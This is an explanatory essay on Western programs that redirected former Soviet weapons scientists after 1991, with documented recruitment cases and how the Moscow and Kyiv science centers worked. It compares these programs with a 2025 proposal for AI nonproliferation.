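# Redirecting Soviet weapons scientists and the risk of AI expertise flowing to rogue actors

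## The Soviet weapons laboratories after 1991 and the fear that scientists would sell their skills

Redirection is the practice of paying people with weapons expertise to do civilian work, so that they are less likely to sell that expertise. The United States, the European Community, Japan and several other governments took it up in the early 1990s, just after the Soviet Union broke apart and left a large and suddenly poor workforce that knew how to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles to carry them. Schweitzer, who had run the largest of the foreign programs, in Moscow, writes in *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) that the programs had engaged tens of thousands of these specialists in civilian work by the end of the decade.

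Governments feared that the scientists would sell their skills to rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups, criminal groups and isolated hostile states. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use the same term for those they think should not obtain the most dangerous AI systems, and at least one of their proposals cites the effort to redirect Soviet weapons scientists as a precedent.

### The weapons complex

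GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) reports that the Soviet Union had set up several hundred institutes to research, develop and produce such weapons. GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits federal programs for the US Congress.

The nuclear branch worked largely in closed cities, which were known by code names and which outsiders could not enter. In the Heritage Foundation paper *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup*, Kosminsky (1992) counted up to ten of these cities, none of which appeared on official maps. Two of them, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, housed the laboratories that designed the warheads. A Los Angeles Times reporter who visited Chelyabinsk-70 in February 1992 (*Former Soviet Nuclear Lab Seeks U.S. Aid*) found it behind a triple barbed-wire fence in a birch forest in the Urals. Families had worked there for generations, and staff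 could not travel abroad until 1987.

The biological branch was better hidden. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that it operated under cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical complex. Western governments learned its full size only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. The missile specialists worked in the aerospace industry and were, by Schweitzer's count, the largest group of concern. Chemical weapons had their own workforce. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping Watch on the New Russia*, Senator Sam Nunn put the chemical stockpile at 40,000 tons or more.

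### Pay, orders and status

The central government had provided nearly all the money for this work. Funding began to slip as early as 1985 and then collapsed. Kosminsky reported that Russia planned to buy half as many weapons in 1992 as the last Soviet budget had provided for. US intelligence expected spending on military research to fall by about 30 percent that year. A National Research Council committee visited the institutes a few years later. *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), its report, found many of them operating on 25 to 50 percent of their 1980 budgets, with salaries often months late. Arzamas-16 reported that its state funding was about a quarter of the pre-1991 level.

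Reported figures for pay vary widely. Cochran and Paine (1992), two analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, told the US Senate in January 1992 that a nuclear weapons expert earned less than $10 a month. A few weeks later, the top salary at Chelyabinsk-70 was 1,500 rubles, or under $15. Schweitzer puts the pay of senior scientists in 1992 at less than $50, and by the middle of the decade the National Research Council committee was repeatedly told that a mid-level researcher earned $100 a month. Much of the variation comes from converting a collapsing currency into dollars, which also makes the scientists look poorer than they were. Kosminsky quotes an American laboratory's study that treated 10,000 rubles a year as a decent Russian salary, and the average at Chelyabinsk-70 was above that. Still, wages came late and prices were rising, and a scientist who could not count on feeding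 a family the next month had reason to listen to offers.

Research also declined. At the Ioffe Institute, a physics institute in St. Petersburg that showed the committee its accounts, salaries rose from 25 percent of spending in 1991 to 65 percent in 1995, while research and equipment fell from nearly half to between 5 and 7 percent. People who had been the elite of Soviet science now sat in laboratories that could not afford experiments. Schweitzer describes a Moscow institute, once part of the missile defense program, that had shrunk from more than 10,000 employees to 2,500. It stayed open by renting four floors to Chinese traders who sold leather jackets and furs. Physicists there and at similar institutes were ready to repair video recorders to get by.

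Most of those who left science stayed in Russia. The National Research Council cites estimates that Russia's institutes employed close to a million scientists and engineers in 1991 and 650,000 to 750,000 by 1994. Only slightly more than 2,000 a year emigrated. The rest went into banking, trade and other business. But these figures cover all of Russian science, and nobody had separate ones for weapons specialists, whose institutes had cut fewer staff than the civilian academies.

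### How many scientists?

Science center officials told GAO that 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists were working in the institutes when the Soviet Union collapsed. That range excludes thousands of junior scientists and technicians. GAO added that precise figures did not exist, and other estimates from the period run from a few hundred people to a million. The British government gave Parliament its own estimate in November 1992, which appears in Hansard (1992), the official record of debates.

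| Source | Whom the estimate covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Early Washington view, in Schweitzer | Scientists of real concern, in all branches | 500 |
| CIA director Robert Gates, in Kosminsky | People able to design nuclear weapons | 1,000–2,000 |
| Cochran and Paine | Nuclear designers, plus people with sensitive knowledge of plutonium and uranium production | 4,000–7,000 |
| Hansard | People with some knowledge of nuclear weapons production | 10,000–15,000 |
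| Schweitzer | Russian specialists with skills of interest to rogue states, including missile engineers | 60,000 |
| GAO | Senior weapons scientists in the former Soviet Union | 30,000–75,000 |
| Gates, in Kosminsky | Everyone involved in producing nuclear weapons | nearly 1,000,000 |

Most of the disagreement is about whom to count. The early Washington figure of 500 rested on the view that only a handful of people could lead a weapons program. Schweitzer thought this badly wrong, because most countries of concern already had their leaders. They lacked narrower specialists who could fill in technical details and, even more, engineers and technicians who had turned a design into a working weapon. Schweitzer's approach would therefore count someone who knows how to build a nozzle that sprays bacteria in breathable droplets, though no one would call that person a weapons designer. This raises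 the total to 60,000: 30,000 in aerospace, 20,000 in the nuclear complex and 10,000 in chemical and biological work.

Secrecy made the scientists harder to count. Some institutes had never let foreigners in, and American officials had to rely on the scientists' own governments to say who had weapons experience. The larger estimates are also less independent than they seem. GAO's range came from officials of the centers that paid the scientists, one of which Schweitzer had directed, and the National Research Council took its figures from him (a core of 10,000 to 20,000 in Russia, and another 40,000 to 50,000 with useful knowledge). These people knew the institutes better than anyone else in the West, but they also ran programs whose budgets depended on the size of the problem. The estimate of 30,000 to 75,000 is best read as a rough order of magnitude, and any claim that a program reached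 a certain share of the scientists is uncertain for the same reason.

### What policymakers feared in early 1992

Secretary of State James Baker went to Chelyabinsk-70 on February 14, 1992, and spoke to about 100 of its scientists. He told them that "outlaw regimes and terrorists may try to exploit your situation" and that the United States and its allies wanted to help them avoid a "terrible choice." American officials at the time named countries including Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea.

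The fear arose mostly because scientists had lost their income, KGB controls on their movements had slackened, and some foreign governments had money to spend. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged in its 1994 report *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union* that nuclear and missile specialists were probably the greatest concern, because their work had few civilian equivalents. A chemist or microbiologist could more easily find another use for the same skills.

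Some people in the laboratories disputed this. Vladislav Nikitin, deputy director at Chelyabinsk-70, told reporters that nobody had left and that he knew of no job offers from abroad. He thought talk of a "brain drain" was giving people the idea of leaving. Some Russians also stood to gain from exaggerating the danger. Kosminsky wanted a much larger aid program but wrote that part of the fear was deliberate hype, citing a deputy minister in Moscow who warned of hundreds of coming Chernobyls while seeking control of the American aid money.

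The mass exodus that newspapers predicted in 1992 never came, as Schweitzer acknowledges. But a handful of the right people could do great damage without showing up in emigration statistics. Still, the lack of an exodus means that the programs began from a plausible argument about scientists' motives, with very little evidence that any had sold their skills.

The scientists helped shape the plan to employ them. Yevgeny Avrorin, the scientific director at Chelyabinsk-70, said that payments for doing nothing were "not acceptable" and that specialists needed interesting work as well as money. Washington and Bonn were negotiating a clearinghouse for peaceful projects, which Baker described as very close to what the scientists wanted. Employing them also looked cheap. Cochran and Paine proposed to employ 7,000 nuclear experts at an average of $2,000 a year, which came to $14 million, or about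 $20 million with travel and administration. Schweitzer recalls that officials on both sides expected the Russian economy to recover within a few years, so they planned projects of one or two years to keep people busy until permanent jobs appeared.

### Nunn–Lugar and the redirection programs

Redirecting weapons scientists was a small part of a larger American effort. Congress passed the *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991*, usually called Nunn–Lugar after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, in response to a Soviet request for help in dismantling nuclear weapons. The act let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million from its existing budget on transporting, storing, safeguarding and destroying nuclear and chemical weapons. In July 1992, GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* found that agencies had not yet tied most of the money to specific projects.

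In October 1992 Congress addressed weapons experts more explicitly in law. It expanded the list of purposes in what is now the U.S. Code's *Authority for programs to facilitate demilitarization* to include preventing the diversion of Soviet weapons expertise to terrorist groups or third countries, and setting up science centers to employ the experts. Through fiscal year 1996 Congress provided $1.5 billion for Nunn–Lugar, by the National Research Council's account, while American contributions to the Moscow center came to a modest $64 million, about 4 percent of that amount. A decade after the law changed, a list of threat-reduction programs by Woolf (2002), of the Congressional Research Service, still included the science centers alongside programs for destroying weapons and guarding nuclear material.

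Four programs did most of the work with scientists:

- The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to create in 1992, paid weapons scientists for civilian research from a base in Moscow.
- The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU), which the United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed to create in 1993, did the same from Kyiv.
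- Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which the US Department of Energy began in 1994 under another name, paid scientists to work on technologies that companies might bring to market.
- The Nuclear Cities Initiative, also an Energy Department program, tried to create civilian jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities and did not pay scientists directly.

Other donors helped Soviet science in general. The International Science Foundation, for instance, gave more than 25,000 scientists emergency grants of $500 each, whether or not they had worked on weapons.

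### The AI question

Three decades later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed a nonproliferation policy for AI. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They define rogue actors as "terrorist groups and small pariah states" and worry that these actors could use AI to engineer a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure.

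Their proposal uses two technical terms, compute and model weights. Compute means the specialized chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of these chips running for months. It produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model or alter it, for example by removing its safeguards.

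The policy has three parts. Compute security means knowing where the advanced chips are and stopping smugglers from moving them. Sellers would need licenses, inspectors would visit data centers, and the chips could report their own location. Information security means protecting the model weights and the research ideas behind them from thieves and insiders. It also includes an international agreement not to publicly release the weights of the most dangerous models, such as one with the skills of an expert virologist. AI security means training the models that the public can use to refuse dangerous requests, filtering their inputs and outputs, and checking who the customers are.

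Hendrycks and colleagues end their discussion of chips with Nunn–Lugar. They write that unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia endangered everyone until the American program helped contain them, and that the United States could urge China to guard its AI chips for the same reason. They treat China as a rival with a shared interest in keeping chips from terrorists, and they think it implausible to secure American AI companies fully against a superpower's spies.

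The paper cites as a precedent the part of Nunn–Lugar that dealt with materials. Its passages on nonproliferation propose nothing comparable to paying the scientists. They treat researchers as a security risk, recommending that companies vet them, limit their access to model weights, and watch for pressure on those who travel to an adversary's country. The closest case to an unemployed Soviet weapons designer is an employee whom an AI company has dismissed and considers a high security risk. The paper proposes that government and companies share information about that person. Its section on making immigration easier for AI scientists comes under economic competitiveness.

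Hendrycks and colleagues argue that compute largely determines what an AI system can do, and note that leading companies spend far more on it than on researchers. If that is right, a rogue actor who hired a few good researchers but had no chips would not get far. Much the same argument could have been made against paying Soviet bomb designers, who could not build a bomb without plutonium, but Western governments paid them anyway. Whether they were right depends on how much knowledge a weapons scientist could take to a new employer and what that employer could do with it.

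## How weapons expertise travels and what a recipient can do with it

Inspectors cannot weigh a physicist's knowledge and seal it in a container, as they can with plutonium. An article from the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, asked why governments that had built elaborate safeguards for nuclear material had built almost none for expertise. Expertise is hard to safeguard partly because people who sell their knowledge still have it, so nothing goes missing. The sale can also take several forms. In 1992 most officials pictured a scientist emigrating to Tehran or Pyongyang. By the end of the decade, Parrish and Robinson (2000), in *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*, were at least as worried about foreign students learning missile engineering in Russia.

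### Five routes

| Route | What passes | How visible it is | What a salary grant could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent emigration | Everything the person can do, including skills nobody has written down | Fairly high: the person needs travel papers, and colleagues notice the absence | A good deal, if money is the reason for leaving |
| Short paid visits | Lectures, advice, help with a particular problem | Low: the trip looks like ordinary academic or business travel | Something, if the person is short of work |
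| Consulting at a distance | Answers, calculations, drawings | Very low | Little: one person can do both jobs |
| Training foreign students at home | Years of teaching and supervised practice | Moderate: enrollment is open, but outsiders may not know what the courses cover | Little: the university wants the students, and the teachers may not qualify for grants |
| Handing over documents | Designs and procedures, which the buyer can copy and resell | Very low: a copy leaves the original in place | Little, beyond making a seller less desperate |

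A grant gave a scientist more reason to refuse a foreign offer if accepting the offer meant losing the grant. The National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996) found that grants from the Moscow center paid for about half of a researcher's time on average, and that recipients stayed at their institutes. A scientist would lose the grant by emigrating but could keep it while answering a foreign client's questions in the evenings. Researchers later surveyed scientists on the separate question of whether grants made them less willing to work for a rogue state.

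### Recruiters and their offers

The clearest case of attempted mass recruitment involved missile engineers from Miass, near Chelyabinsk. Most of them worked at the Makeyev Design Bureau, which was responsible for submarine-launched missiles and the shorter-range Scud, which North Korea was already copying and selling. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments* reconstructs the case from press reports. In February 1992 a Russian named Anatoliy Rubtsov began offering specialists there $1,500 to $4,000 a month to work abroad. He posed as a government official but was working for North Korea. In August ten of his recruits flew to North Korea to check that the offer was real.

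On October 15, 1992, Russian police stopped 32 engineers at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport as they prepared to leave. They stopped a second group on November 5, bringing the total to 64. The authorities kept the first group at a rest house near Moscow for two months, then sent them back to Miass. The Independent's *Russia blocks scientists' departure* carried a Russian security official's account of the October incident and reported that Moscow had expelled two North Korean diplomats over it. In January 1993 North Korea promised not to hire Russian missile or nuclear scientists, after a Russian deputy foreign minister threatened to suspend diplomatic relations.

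The Russian authorities confirmed the missile engineers' attempt, so there is little doubt that it happened. South Korean media reports that Russia also stopped nuclear physicists on their way to North Korea are less well supported. One account gave their number as ten and another as 36. The larger group supposedly tried to leave from Khabarovsk airport, which reportedly had no scheduled flights to North Korea. The Independent called the missile engineers "nuclear weapons specialists," so some of the reported physicists may have been the same people.

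It is also uncertain whether the arrests kept the scientists out of North Korea. IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles* reports that American, Russian and South Korean intelligence officials later concluded that some of them reached the country and offered blueprints and advice. (The article dates the arrests to the summer of 1993, which must be wrong, because Russian news agencies reported them that February.) American analysts found the missiles themselves more persuasive. One that North Korea tested successfully in June 2016 appears to share its engine and many design features with a Soviet submarine missile from the Makeyev bureau. The resemblance is good evidence of a transfer between the two countries, but it doesn't show whether people, drawings or hardware were transferred. In any case, the successful test came more than 24 years after Rubtsov began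 recruiting.

Iran's approaches to biologists, by contrast, led to many conversations but few recruits. A December 1998 New York Times investigation, summarized in Issues in Science and Technology, found that Iran had offered former bioweapons scientists in Russia, Kazakhstan and Moldova up to $5,000 a month. At home they earned an average of about $100 a month, and sometimes they were not paid at all. The Iranian visitors usually talked about scientific exchanges or business, but two Russian scientists said the visitors had asked them outright to help develop biological weapons. Valeriy Lipkin, the deputy director of a Russian Academy of Sciences institute, said he and his colleagues were invited in 1997 to work in Tehran for a while, an offer his institute declined.

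The approaches are well attested, because people who received them described them to reporters. The evidence that anyone accepted is weaker. Russian scientists told the New York Times that at least five colleagues had gone to Iran, but this account is secondhand. An Iranian opposition group, which had its own reasons for making the charge, said in January 1999 that several Russians had signed up, some on one-year contracts. Tucker and Vogel (2000), in *Preventing the Proliferation of Chemical and Biological Weapon Materials and Know-How*, quote a London newspaper's claim that Iran's Russian recruits had "saved years of experiments," but offer no independent evidence for it.

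Most of the scientists turned down fifty times their salary because few Russians wanted to leave their families and live in an unfamiliar culture. In a study for the RAND Corporation of how expertise might leak from the Soviet weapons complexes, Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005) argued more generally that various barriers and disincentives kept the number of actual cases low, although a simple model of supply and demand would predict a large trade between poor sellers and rich buyers.

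Scientists willing to sell their expertise did not always find a buyer. Igor Domaradskij had been a leading figure at Obolensk, one of the main Soviet bioweapons centers. In his 1995 memoir, he wrote that he was desperate for work and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992, then to the president of Kalmykia, a small republic inside Russia, in May 1993. He reported no reply from either. He had little reason to invent such a story about himself, but the memoir is the only evidence for it. China was also a major power with its own weapons laboratories, so if it had hired him, that would not have armed a rogue actor in the sense used here.

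The clearest case of a terrorist group hiring state-trained weapons staff comes from Iraq and did not involve Soviet scientists. In January 2015 US Central Command announced that an air strike near Mosul had killed Abu Malik, a chemical weapons engineer for the Islamic State. It said he had worked at Muthanna, Saddam Hussein's main chemical weapons plant, and had joined al-Qaeda in Iraq, the Islamic State's forerunner, in 2005. His biography rests on that statement. A second man, Suleiman al-Afari, whom American forces captured in 2016, told the Washington Post in 2019 that he was a geologist at the industry ministry, hoping to keep his job, when the Islamic State took over Mosul in 2014. He said the group asked him to help make mustard gas and he agreed. Press reports after his capture had called him a veteran of Saddam's weapons program, which does not fit well with his account.

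A joint investigation by the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that the Islamic State had used mustard gas in the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015. But mustard gas is a weapon from the First World War, and the group held a large city with laboratories and industrial stores. Al-Afari did not have to emigrate to work for the group, because it had conquered the place where he lived. A foreign research grant probably could not have reached him there.

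### Visits, teaching and work on the side

Vyacheslav Danilenko's work in Iran is the most closely examined case of a former Soviet weapons specialist helping a foreign program, and people still disagree about what he did. Gorwitz's *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, which draws on open publications, describes his almost thirty years at Chelyabinsk-70, where he specialized in the physics of explosions. Controlled explosions also have a civilian use, because they can turn graphite into tiny diamonds for industrial polishing. In 1995, while looking for work, Danilenko contacted the Iranian embassy and offered to help Iran make these diamonds.

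The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear programs, described him without naming him in a November 2011 report. The agency had confirmed by three separate routes, including an interview with him, that he was in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002 (IAEA, 2011). He was ostensibly there for the diamonds, and he also lectured on explosion physics. The agency wrote that it had "strong indications" that his work had helped Iran develop explosives and measuring equipment relevant to a nuclear weapon.

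Danilenko denied it. He told RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, that he understood nothing about nuclear physics and had only taught Iranians how to make diamonds. If he had known state secrets, he said, Iran would not have let him leave so freely. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, called this "preposterous." He pointed out that the man who hired Danilenko ran the center then in charge of Iran's secret nuclear work, and asked why such a person would bother with polishing powder. Albright also noted that an instrument in a 2003 Iranian experiment matched one Danilenko had described in a research paper more than a decade earlier.

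Later evidence has weakened one part of the skeptics' case. Porter (2011), in *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim*, reported that a former IAEA inspector rejected the claim that Iran had built a special chamber for explosive tests, which news reports had linked to Danilenko. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents out of Iran. In *The Iran Nuclear Archive*, Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2019), a group from Harvard's Belfer Center, describe many photographs of the chamber in that archive. The group had no Farsi speakers or experts in authenticating documents, and Israeli officials selected the material it saw. Iran says the archive is fake, but the group found the case that it was real convincing because the archive was so detailed and agreed so well with public records. Danilenko's background and presence in Iran are certain, and his knowledge probably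 helped the weapons program. The photographs do not settle how much he knew about the purpose of his lectures, and his intent remains disputed.

According to Israeli officials, the archive shows that more than a dozen foreign experts from several countries helped Iran. Only Danilenko's role had been public before. Arnold and colleagues concluded that the fear of a nuclear brain drain had been warranted and that policies to discourage it "may have been less successful than hoped." They do not say how many of the experts came from the former Soviet Union, so the number does not show how often the science centers failed. But it does weaken the argument that the small number of known cases meant few scientists had passed on their expertise, since some of the world's best-funded intelligence services had watched Iran closely for years and missed most of these people.

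Danilenko is also the kind of person a redirection grant might have reached. He had a useful skill and no work, and he approached Iran himself. But he held a Ukrainian passport, and the Kyiv center was only getting started in 1995. He had also left the weapons laboratory, so a program that found recipients through such laboratories could easily have missed him.

In other cases an employer arranged the visit. Parrish and Robinson report that in July 1998 Russia's Federal Security Service admitted that two air-defense missile firms had sent employees to Iran on falsified papers to get around travel restrictions. They also cite a Chinese report, which is much weaker evidence, that Ukrainian missile experts helped North Korea on site with a test launch in August 1998. In 1992 Russia and Syria agreed to set up a Syrian center for ecological protection that would also study defenses against chemical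 weapons. According to Tucker and Vogel, three of the Russian scientists involved had reportedly worked on a new family of Soviet nerve agents. A grant that supplements an expert's salary does not remove a firm's or government's reason for sending the expert abroad.

Weapons expertise can also spread through teaching. The Baltic State Technical University in St. Petersburg was training Iranian students, and the United States protested repeatedly that they were learning missile technology. The Federal Security Service closed the program in July 1998 on national security grounds. There is no public record of the curriculum, so outsiders cannot tell how much the students learned. Western sources accused a second university, Bauman in Moscow, of similar training. After speaking with its faculty in September 1999, researchers found that the teachers had a weak grasp of nonproliferation rules.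 Parrish and Robinson called the problem "brain drain through training." They noted that the American programs were badly suited to stop it because scientists with grants could still take part in other programs, and the grants had not been aimed at technical universities.

There is almost no evidence of weapons scientists consulting remotely. In 1999, Jonathan Tucker suggested in Issues in Science and Technology that scientists could be "moonlighting by modem," quietly advising foreign weapons projects by fax and email while keeping their jobs, but he named nobody who had done it. The lack of known cases is weak evidence either way, because this kind of help would be the hardest to detect.

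Documents leave more evidence, because copies turn up. Iran has acknowledged receiving a document on how to work uranium metal. The IAEA traced it to a clandestine supply network that also gave Libya a larger package with details of a weapon design. Members of the network kept electronic versions on computers in several places. People who study weapons programs have long disputed how much the buyers could do with these instructions alone.

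### Why expertise transfers poorly

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and by working with others, and that written instructions do not fully convey. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case for its importance in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed American weapons designers, who said their craft took years to learn beside experienced colleagues. Designers needed judgment to know when to trust their computer models. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if weapons design and testing stopped for long enough, some of this skill would die with the people who had it, and a later program would have to reinvent it.

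Even countries that started with outside help took years to test a bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on it and spied for Moscow, but did not test a copy until 1949. Britain had sent its own scientists to the wartime project and did not test a bomb until 1952. These delays are limited evidence of how much the help was worth, because both countries spent much of that time building reactors and producing plutonium, which they would have had to do even with perfect instructions.

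Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applied the argument to biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), where the need for scarce materials is a much smaller obstacle. Living organisms behave differently when conditions change, so a procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another. One of her examples is the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which was assigned to produce an anthrax weapon that other Soviet facilities had already developed. Although the plant had their written procedures and the full support of the state, the work took years and required specialists from the older sites to come and work there.

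Her argument is about organizations as much as individuals. Different people hold different parts of the knowledge and have to talk to one another to make it work, which secrecy discourages. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and scientifically trained members, yet its earlier attempts to use biological weapons failed. One recruit from a Soviet institute would have brought such a group a single specialty. However, the cult's chemical program did kill people, even though it fell well short of what the cult wanted, so a poor weapon may be enough for terrorists.

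In *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005), the political scientist Alexander Montgomery similarly argued that a state that buys nuclear designs and parts will not necessarily have a bomb soon, because its own engineers still have to learn to make the equipment work. His later essay *Stop Helping Me* argued that foreign assistance sometimes impedes a nuclear program.

### What one person can add

But a recipient seldom starts from nothing. Schweitzer held that countries of concern already had leaders for their programs but lacked narrower specialists. If so, tacit knowledge is a reason to worry about individuals, because someone who has done the work before can help a great deal when a team is stuck on something that no manual explains. Iran around 2000 fits this description, with institutes, a budget, equipment and approval from its political leaders. Arnold and colleagues judged that by 2003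 Iran had finished a weapon design and was preparing to manufacture, with foreign help in several areas, though it was still far from having the nuclear material.

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, is the usual example of how much one person can do. From 1972 he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, the European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the firms that made the parts. Pakistan was producing enriched uranium by the early 1980s. Without him it would have had to develop the centrifuge itself or find another source, so he probably saved it years, though nobody can say how many.

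But Khan had help. The government gave him a laboratory, a large staff and a generous budget, and he could buy equipment from European suppliers because export controls were loose at the time. A separate organization, the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, did much of the work on the weapons themselves. Besides his skill, Khan brought the stolen designs and the list of suppliers, which would have been valuable to anyone who had them.

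Khan's later career as a seller is a better test because several countries received similar help. His network supplied Iran and Libya with centrifuge technology, and in 1990 it made Iraq an unsolicited offer. Libya bought a weapon design and parts for thousands of centrifuges, but it had enriched essentially no uranium when it gave up the program in December 2003. Iran first dealt with the network in 1987 and still had hardly any centrifuges running in 2003, but it kept working and eventually built a large enrichment industry of its own. Libya and Iran had different results mainly because of the engineers and institutions each already had.

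The evidence doesn't fully support either side of the dispute. A single expert can save a capable program years, which is too large an effect to dismiss on the grounds that knowledge is tacit. The same expert would be worth much less to a recipient with no team, equipment or material. So the danger from any one scientist depended heavily on the employer, and on this evidence a determined state with an existing program was a greater worry than a terrorist group. Chemical weapons are a partial exception, since a group can do harm with fairly crude ones.

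### Technicians, retirees and administrators

If a program needs a team, many of the people worth recruiting never designed anything. Parachini and colleagues argued that the threat extended beyond scientists to highly skilled technicians, retirees, and administrative and support staff who could provide sensitive information. This fits the emphasis on tacit knowledge, because a technician who has run a process for twenty years may know more about why it fails than the scientist who invented it.

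These were also the people the institutes let go. Obolensk lost 54 percent of its staff between 1990 and 1996 but only 28 percent of its scientists with doctorates. Some directors of former bioweapons centers deliberately dismissed junior scientists and technicians to keep their best researchers. That may have been sensible management, but it put people with practical weapons knowledge out of work.

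Senior officials could also sell access to materials. In 1995 the Russian authorities charged Anatoliy Kuntsevich, a former general in the chemical troops, with shipping 800 kilograms of chemical weapons ingredients to Syrian buyers and trying to smuggle another 5.5 tons. He lost his post, but the authorities later dropped the charges. If the accusation was true, a research salary would have been irrelevant, because he was offering the chemicals themselves. Dismissed technicians and pensioners might well have welcomed such a salary, but they had no laboratory to work in.

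## How the Moscow and Kyiv centers chose projects and paid scientists

The Moscow and Kyiv centers paid people through research projects, so a scientist needed a team, an institute and a work plan to get paid. This left out most of the dismissed technicians and pensioners. But the governments funding the centers could check on each grant, because it covered named people working on a stated problem in a building that an auditor could visit.

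### Two agreements

Negotiators initialled the agreement for the Moscow center on May 24, 1992, in Lisbon, according to the *ISTC Fact Sheet*, but the center did not open for almost two years. *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998) attributes part of the delay to translating the agreement into all the European Community's official languages. The translation took so long that the agreement got caught up in President Boris Yeltsin's fight with the Russian parliament.

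The deputies also complained, according to the National Research Council's *Introduction and Background* (1996), that diplomatic status would give the center's staff a license to spy, that auditors would get into secret sites, and that the text did too little to protect Russian inventions. Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in October 1993, before it had ratified the agreement. In December the four founding parties signed a protocol that let the center operate anyway, and it opened in March 1994. Russian police had stopped the missile engineers from Miass at the airport more than a year earlier, so the largest known recruiting attempt came before the center could offer anyone an alternative.

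A governing board of member governments set the center's policy and approved its projects. A secretariat under an executive director did the daily work. GAO found that most of the senior managers came from the countries that funded the center, while nearly all the staff who handled projects were Russian. Russia also supplied the building.

The Kyiv center worked in almost the same way. Its founding treaty, the *Agreement To Establish a Science and Technology Center in Ukraine* (National Research Council, 1996), repeats much of the Moscow text. It adds the cleanup of reactor accidents to the list of useful research, a natural concern after Chernobyl. The Moscow center had a standing committee of scientists to advise it on proposals, while the Kyiv director consulted outside experts directly.

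The two centers differed more in their members and size. Canada and Sweden helped found the Kyiv center but not the Moscow one, and the European Union took Sweden's place in Kyiv in 1998. The Kyiv center began funding projects in 1995, a year after Moscow, and by 2001 it also worked in Georgia and Uzbekistan. The Moscow center covered Russia, Armenia, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. By March 2001 the Kyiv center had received about one-sixth as much project money as the Moscow center, and it depended far more on one donor.

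| Source of project funding, 1994 to March 2001 ($ million) | Both centers | Moscow | Kyiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 159.3 | 126.6 | 32.7 |
| European Union | 104.6 | 98.3 | 6.3 |
| Japan | 37.1 | 36.4 | 0.7 |
| Other countries | 16.3 | 16.2 | 0.1 |
| Private companies | 9.3 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Canada | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| All sources | 328.5 | 283.2 | 45.3 |

The United States supplied 45 percent of the project money in Moscow and 72 percent in Kyiv. These are GAO's figures, with two streams of American money added together.

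Each funding party chose the projects it would pay for instead of contributing to a common pool, so the centers had several sets of priorities at once. Japan, for example, supported for six years an observatory on the Kamchatka peninsula that looked for electromagnetic signs of coming earthquakes, according to the ISTC's annual report for 2005. The American procedure is the best documented, and by 2001 the United States was the only funding party that reviewed every proposal at both centers.

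### The proposal and the host state

Alessi and Lehman describe a typical Russian project, led by the weapons laboratory at Sarov (formerly Arzamas-16) with several other institutes as partners. The team first wrote a proposal listing the participants and their specialties and experience. The center's rules, in the National Research Council's *Statute of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), also required a description of the expected results, a budget broken down by type of cost, and a promise to admit auditors.

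Most applicants had never written such a proposal, because Soviet institutes had rarely competed for money. The center's project managers spent much of their time helping teams draft proposals, and the National Research Council thought this would help the scientists win grants elsewhere.

At both centers, the proposal then needed written consent from the government on whose territory the team would work. This rule protected state secrets and made the program acceptable to Moscow, but it also limited the funding parties to people whom the host state was willing to show them.

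The centers approved most proposals, but the serious gap was among institutes that never submitted one. GAO reported in 2001 that four biological weapons institutes under the Russian Defense Ministry had submitted nothing to the Moscow center, so the State Department had no access to their senior scientists. The Acronym Institute quotes an earlier GAO finding that Russia had "consistently rebuffed" American efforts to inspect the ministry's institutes. Outsiders were least sure that weapons work had stopped at these institutes. Because the military still wanted their staff, these scientists may have been better paid and less tempted than others to sell their expertise, but nobody outside Russia could find out.

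Moving into civilian biology was easier, though it took time. In 1995 only 4 percent of the specialists on the Moscow center's projects had a background in biological weapons, compared with 63 percent from nuclear weapons. A National Research Council committee considered the effort on biological and chemical weapons too small for the threat. By 2001 biotechnology was the largest field, with 39 percent of new project money, according to figures in the ISTC's *Annual Report* (2001). The change is large, although a project's field is only a rough guide to its members' former work.

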